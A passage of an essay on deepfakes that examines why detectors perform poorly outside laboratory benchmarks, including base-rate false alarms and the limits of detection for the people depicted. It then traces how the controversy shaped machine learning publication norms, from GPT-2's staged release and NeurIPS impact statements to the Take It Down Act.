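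Detectors would probably do better on typical uploads than these results suggest, since people often sent TrueMedia.org things they could not judge themselves. But journalists most need help with difficult cases. Detectors also did worse when only some of the faces in a video were fake, or when the forger had changed an object or the setting but not the faces. Most academic datasets contain neither kind of fake.

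Work from 2026 gives little reason to think the gap has closed. The survey *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists a detector with an AUC of about 99% on FaceForensics++ and a similar laboratory set, but only about 80% on WildDeepfake, a set of fakes gathered from the internet. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites audits of commercial tools that found a similar drop on real political deepfakes, and a test in which simple changes to image quality defeated most open-source detectors. *VendorBench-100* (2026) cites research in which small, deliberate changes to an image fooled detectors that otherwise did well.

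Entirely generated video is a newer problem. The benchmark *DF26* (2026) contains public-speaking scenes from seven current video generation set-ups, and several leading detectors did little better than chance on it. Some did well on one generator and worse than chance on another, which an average score would hide. People also found these fakes harder to recognise than older ones. The researchers made the videos themselves, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well detectors handle the videos people actually post.

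*What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) examines why laboratory scores keep rising with little benefit outside the laboratory. One explanation is shortcut learning, in which a detector picks up accidental differences between the real and fake halves of a dataset, as Güera and Delp's network may have done with film clips. To check for this, the researchers measured how well a general-purpose image network's features could separate real from fake without any training on forgery. If such a network does well on a benchmark, a high score there is poor evidence that a detector has learned the signs of forgery.

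### Why most alarms would be false

Even a much better detector would struggle to search a large platform, because almost everything people upload is real. Take a hypothetical million videos, of which 1,000 are fake, and a detector that catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real videos. It raises 950 correct alarms. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 real videos, which makes 49,950 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

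$$\frac{950}{950 + 49{,}950} \approx 1.9\%.$$

About one in every 54 flagged videos would be fake. For half of them to be fake, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than one real video in a thousand while still catching 95% of the fakes.

The assumption of one fake in a thousand may be too high, since Dolhansky and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the true ratio might be below one in a million. At one in a million, the same detector would raise about 50,000 false alarms for every actual fake. They therefore argued that accuracy is the wrong measure for this task, and that researchers should report what share of a detector's alarms would be correct at realistic proportions of real and fake videos. When Dolhansky and colleagues gave each false alarm 100 times its usual weight, that share fell steeply for the challenge's best models.

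### What detection does for the person depicted

The members of r/deepfakes already knew the videos were fake, so even a perfect detector would have given them no new information. Detection, like publicity, protects viewers from deception, which matters a great deal for a forged political speech or a fake bank governor recommending an investment. But it does not protect a woman whose face appears in a pornographic video, because the video harms her even if nobody believes it is real.

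No analysis of pixels can establish whether the woman depicted consented, which is what matters to her. A perfect detector would flag a clip of Nicolas Cage as Amy Adams just as it would a pornographic deepfake, and it would pass a genuine intimate video that a former partner had posted without permission.

The best reply is that a platform has to find such material before it can remove it. Dolhansky and colleagues note that forensic experts can examine a single important video but cannot review the hundreds of thousands that people upload every day. A detector could help choose which videos a moderator sees, and false alarms are less of a problem if the videos have already been filtered in some other way. Suppose users have reported 1,000 sexual videos as fakes and half of the reports are correct. The same hypothetical detector would raise 475 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so 95% of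 its alarms would be right. Real detectors do not yet perform that well on fakes in circulation, and some of their mistakes would affect adult performers, whose genuine videos a platform might delete.

Detectors can be a useful aid to moderation, but they address only part of the harm. When a platform bans intimate videos posted without consent, real or fake, a woman who finds one of herself should not need a detector to get it removed. Detection would help her most before she knows the video exists. It also depends on the platform wanting to remove the material, and MrDeepFakes had no reason to do so because its business was hosting deepfakes.

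## Did the controversy change how machine learning research is published?

While some researchers built detectors, others proposed changing how the field published its work. Deepfakes or manipulated video appear in most of their proposals, but usually as one example among several. The fiercest argument about publication began a year after Reddit's ban and was about machine-generated text.

### The default in 2018

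In 2018, a researcher who finished a project normally submitted a short paper to a conference, posted a copy online without waiting for the reviewers, and put the code on GitHub. Shevlane explains why this left researchers with little say over how others used their work in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with people in AI research. Reviewers judged a paper on its scientific merit. Once it was out, its authors could expect a citation but could not stop anyone from applying the idea.

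Researchers thought of code as something others need in order to check an experiment. But code and trained models are also working tools that people can use. Shevlane writes that they are shared with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because people treat them as scientific knowledge and not as possible hazards.

There were good reasons to publish code openly by default. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, set them out in *OpenAI*, a 2019 appeal to the company published in The Gradient. Open code lets researchers build on each other's work without starting again, and lets outsiders check impressive claims. It also opens the field to people without a university's resources, since anyone can copy a project and rent a graphics processor for a few cents an hour. Open code allowed Gaurav Oberoi to try face-swapping for about $36, and it benefited the members of r/deepfakes in the same way.

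### A warning that began before deepfakes

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) appeared two weeks after the ban, but it drew on a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017, months before the first deepfakes appeared on Reddit. Some researchers had been worried for longer. The earliest use of the phrase "malicious use of AI" that Shevlane found is from 2016, by Ian Goodfellow, the inventor of generative adversarial networks. Goodfellow called it the most important issue in AI safety, though his examples were defeating the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots and, later, targeted assassination.

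Brundage and colleagues were mainly interested in security. They included manipulated videos among the political threats, alongside surveillance and targeted propaganda. They proposed that researchers explore risk assessments before publication in areas of special concern, and "central access" licensing, which would let people use a system without getting their own copy. They asked whether it might sometimes be right to delay or abandon publication, but left the question open and did not call for withholding any particular kind of result. They also conceded that limiting the spread of a method would be difficult, since other people reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks.

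### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

OpenAI, where several of the report's contributors worked, tried withholding a model a year later. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI chose pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points. The model could continue a prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish a paper and a small version with 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It would withhold the full version, with 1.5 billion, along with the training data and training code, because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce spam and abuse in bulk.

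In May, OpenAI began calling this a staged release, which means publishing weaker versions of a model first and stronger ones later, while watching for misuse. It released a medium version that month, a larger one in August and the full model in November.

OpenAI's announcement mentions deepfakes twice. It says people would need to be sceptical of text, as deepfakes already required them to be of images, and a footnote suggests that politicians consider penalties for misuse, as some had proposed for deepfakes. People at OpenAI had been making the comparison for a while. A senior member of the company, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled telling people in 2018 that it had "deep fakes for text" and asking whether that was something to worry about.

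Other motives seem to have mattered more. Some of the people Cameron spoke to told the company not to release the model before the November 2018 US midterms, and another OpenAI interviewee mentioned misinformation on Facebook. Cameron also wanted to set a precedent while the stakes were low, because he expected models to become much more powerful within a few years. The announcement never mentions pornography. Deepfakes gave OpenAI a comparison that people would understand, but there is little sign that events on r/deepfakes drove the decision.

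Many machine learning researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, they suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity and thought it was damaging academic openness, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, told VentureBeat that withholding the model would hurt students and researchers with few resources and do little to stop malicious users from replicating it. Shevlane also attributes the hostility to professional resentment, because calling a model dangerous implies that it is a breakthrough, and university researchers already felt that company laboratories took too much credit. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 must be dangerous because it had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points.

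It is harder to establish how r/MachineLearning reacted to the news. Hugh Zhang's article mentions a debate on Twitter and Reddit and includes a picture captioned "Classic Reddit snark", but it does not name the subreddit. Mockery would fit the mood among researchers elsewhere, but that is weak evidence of what the forum as a whole thought.

In his own objection, Hugh Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop and deepfakes. He argued that society has to restrict destructive technologies, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once the public knows about them. Like other arguments for publicity, this one applies better to fake news than to the videos on r/deepfakes. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise for an especially risky deceptive technology, provided that OpenAI committed to a release date. OpenAI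 never set one in advance, but it published the full model after about nine months.

OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 depended on other people's cooperation. Several researchers reproduced the model in whole or in part during 2019. One of them, Connor Leahy, said he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers. Shevlane doubts that a field can rely on such restraint. ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted more than 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations in 2020, and universities have little power to stop their staff from publishing. Staging the release of a face-swapping method would have been harder still, because it could be trained on one gaming graphics card.

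### How research turns into misuse

A few months after OpenAI's announcement, Ovadya and Whittlestone returned to faces and voices in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*. Their proposal is the most directly connected of all these to what happened on r/deepfakes. Their first example of harm already under way is the use of face-swapping to harass journalists, and they cite a Washington Post article about fake pornography.

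They trace misuse through three stages: awareness, deployment and sustained use. Their main example is voice cloning. A scammer has to learn that the technique exists, and may have to convince a boss that it is worth paying for. Somebody then has to make it work, which depends on how much detail the researchers published, how easily users can bypass any safeguards, and whether the gang can find people with the right skills. It also helps if the technique fits something the gang already does. In the United States it was easy to fake the number a call came from, so scammers could add a cloned voice to an existing phone scam. The scammer will keep using the technique only if it seems profitable.

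Face-swapping went through all three stages quickly. Press coverage made people aware of it, FakeApp removed most of the skill required, and paying customers on MrDeepFakes gave makers a reason to continue. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an "access ratchet" because wider access is hard to reverse. Their example of a technique that stopped early is Face2Face, which transfers expressions between faces. It had existed for three years, but its researchers had not shared the code and nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product. Whether a lack of misuse shows that a method is safe therefore depends on how much work is still needed to turn it into a usable tool.

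Ovadya and Whittlestone argue that researchers have more options than releasing everything or nothing. A team can decide what to release, from a rough description of the idea to a detailed paper, training data, a trained model, source code or a ready-to-run program. It can publish at once, on a fixed date, in stages, or only after an outside event, such as another team announcing the same result. It can also choose who gets access: the public, people who apply and pass a check, organisations that have passed an audit, or a circle of trusted research groups. For example, a team with a new face-swapping method could publish the paper immediately and give the trained model only to people who build detectors.

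They also list protections for the tools. A developer can require consent from the person being imitated, add a watermark, keep a central record of every alteration, or refrain from training the system to evade detectors. The voice-cloning company Lyrebird made users read particular phrases aloud so that they could not just submit recordings of somebody else. A consent check like this addresses the wrong done to the women on r/deepfakes much better than a watermark does. It works best when the company runs the software, because users of open code can delete the check.

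Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, acknowledges several obstacles to withholding research. Two harmless pieces of research can be dangerous in combination, and a team that holds back may lose out to one that does not. Progress can also come in steps so small that none stands out as the one to stop, and the paper gives deepfakes as an example. This may be the most serious difficulty for anyone who thinks the field should have kept face-swapping private, because there was no single paper to withhold. A rule about releasing code and finished tools would have been easier to apply than a rule about ideas, because the large jump in access came when somebody packaged the method.

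Ovadya and Whittlestone trace the quarrel over release to four disagreements:

- **The value of openness.** Some researchers regard it as a principle and object to any restriction, while others will trade some of it for safety.
- **The size of the risks.** Misuse could be very harmful, but secrecy could concentrate power in a few laboratories, and talk of danger could cause needless panic.
- **Whether restrictions work.** Sceptics think a determined person will get the technology eventually. Their opponents think that even a delay gives society time to prepare defences.
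- **What will be needed later.** People who expect much more powerful systems soon want to practise careful release now, even if current models do not require it.

OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-2 in stages relied heavily on the last of these. Deepfakes are more relevant to whether restrictions work, and the evidence there is mixed. Users of MrDeepFakes got around most obstacles but found some of them burdensome. Ovadya and Whittlestone do not take a side, but they recommend regular workshops, outside experts to assess risky proposals, and shared systems for vetting people who ask for access. At the time, teams vetted applicants by searching for them on Google.

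### Does publishing help attackers or defenders?

Both sides of the GPT-2 argument borrowed ideas from computer security, where a person who finds a flaw in a program often tells its maker first and the public later. OpenAI described its policy as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, observe that ideas from computer security are especially well suited to arguing for prompt and full disclosure. Teams that released language models after GPT-2 relied on these ideas. One at the University of Washington built a fake news generator, Grover, because it believed that imitating an attacker would help defenders.

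The case for disclosing a flaw is strong in computer security because the program's maker can usually repair it. Attackers might have found the flaw anyway, and knowing about it is much less useful to them once users have the repair. No comparable repair can protect a woman from having her face swapped into a video, and a detector is a poor substitute.

Releasing face-swapping code and trained models to everyone probably helps attackers more than defenders. The people who misuse the software are numerous and anonymous, and links to academic code were common on MrDeepFakes. Defenders also gain from publication, since the FaceForensics++ team needed working face-swap software to make training data for its detectors. But few laboratories do such work, and a developer could give them access individually. The balance is less clear for a paper that only describes a method, because turning the method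 into a program takes skill and other researchers need the paper to understand what is possible.

### Reviewing research before it appears

NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, made the most visible change to the rules. In 2020 it required every paper to include a statement of the work's possible effects on society. This made authors write about misuse but did not require them to withhold anything. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) report in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the conference also sent some papers to ethics advisers and rejected four on ethical grounds.

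A year later NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors state, among other things, whether they have discussed harmful effects. Its guidance uses deepfakes to illustrate which harms authors need to discuss. A paper that improves the quality of generative models may reasonably mention that people could use them for deepfakes, but a paper on a general method for training neural networks need not mention that it would help someone make deepfakes faster. This is the controversy's clearest effect on a conference's rules, although the example concerns disinformation rather than pornography. In later versions, authors also report what safeguards accompany the release of high-risk models, including image generators.

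In April 2019, the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, released a blog post about when it is appropriate to publish high-stakes research. The timing suggests that GPT-2 prompted the post. In 2021 the consortium recommended that conferences make a paper's likely consequences part of peer review. Its 2023 guidelines on synthetic media dealt with deepfakes directly, but were aimed more at companies that build tools and those who make or distribute the content than at researchers.

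Researchers were more open to pre-publication review than the reaction to GPT-2 might suggest. In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Of the respondents, 59% agreed that "machine learning research institutions (including firms, governments, and universities) should practice pre-publication review" (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). The survey defined this as "a strong norm or policy" of holding "informed, substantive, and serious" discussions about the ethics of publishing.

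The question was about holding a discussion, which is a much milder demand than withholding a result. Answers about what researchers must share are more revealing. While 84% said researchers must share a general description of their methods every time, only 22% said the same of the trained model. Most respondents could therefore have accepted a policy like OpenAI's without giving up what they thought essential to science. The survey cannot show that deepfakes changed anyone's mind, since nobody had asked researchers the same question before 2018. Only 524 of the 3,030 people contacted answered any of it, and those with strong views about ethics may have been more likely to reply.

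### Who has to apply the restrictions now

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which it announced in 2020. It kept the model on its own computers and let people use it through an online interface, much like the central access that Brundage and colleagues had suggested. The company can see how customers use the model and can end their access. Shevlane considers this the most radical departure from academic publishing of the three he studied, and the one that gives a laboratory the most responsibility for the effects of its work.

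Companies took different approaches to releasing image generators. In 2022 OpenAI offered DALL-E 2 only as a service, while Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download and modify. Openness also remained normal on r/MachineLearning, where a post archived in January 2022 announced that another image generator, ruDALL-E, was open source. Conference rules do not determine whether a company releases a model, because it can do so without submitting a paper.

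Much of the pressure has since moved to the companies that host software and images. Google's ban on training deepfakes on Colab and GitHub's removal of DeepFaceLab both restricted tools that had been public for years. In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which the House passed shortly before MrDeepFakes closed, became law in May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic computer-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and gave them until May 2026 to set up a removal process. In September 2025, the Manhattan District Attorney also targeted websites by seizing their domains.

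The Act covers the publication of images, so a researcher does not break it by posting a new face-swapping method online. It applies however the image was made, and no one has to decide which of many small advances is the dangerous one. However, the law does nothing until an image exists. The person depicted must then find the image and ask the platform to remove it, or have someone ask for her, before the platform's 48-hour deadline for removal begins to run.
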